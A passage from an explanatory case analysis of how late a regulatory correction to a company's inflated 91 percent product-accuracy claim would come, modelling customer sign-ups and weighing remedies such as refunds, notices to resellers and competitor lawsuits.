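A correction within six weeks of launch would be very quick. NAD took about seven months to deal with Apple's advertising, and Cox had stopped or mostly wound down Active Listening by the middle of 2024, nearly two years before the FTC announced its case.

The correction would still come too late for most of Larkfield's customers. Suppose 4,000 businesses sign up in the first week and the number halves each week after that, for a total of about 8,000. By 14 April, 7,875 of them (98 percent) have signed up, so correcting the web page helps only the last 125. If Larkfield had lodged its evidence on launch day, the regulator could have saved ten days, but about 95 percent would still have signed up before the correction.

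The correction therefore has to reach people who have relied on the claim. Larkfield should email every customer with the new figure and let them cancel within 60 days for a refund, much as Evolv had to let some schools out of their contracts. It should also tell resellers and any journalists it briefed, and post the correction on the accounts that carried the original claim. Some customers won't cancel, because they have already trained their staff and connected Tern 4 to their systems.

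Other effects are harder to reverse. If Larkfield raised money on 20 March, its investors would have to rely on securities law. The competitor could sue for lost sales, but it would have to prove which customers it lost because of the 91 percent figure. A newspaper may correct its article, but most people who read the first version may not see the correction.

To protect the businesses that bought in the first week, someone had to stop the claim before 3 March. An employee who had seen the 270 edited answers could have stopped it, as could a manager who expected an audit.
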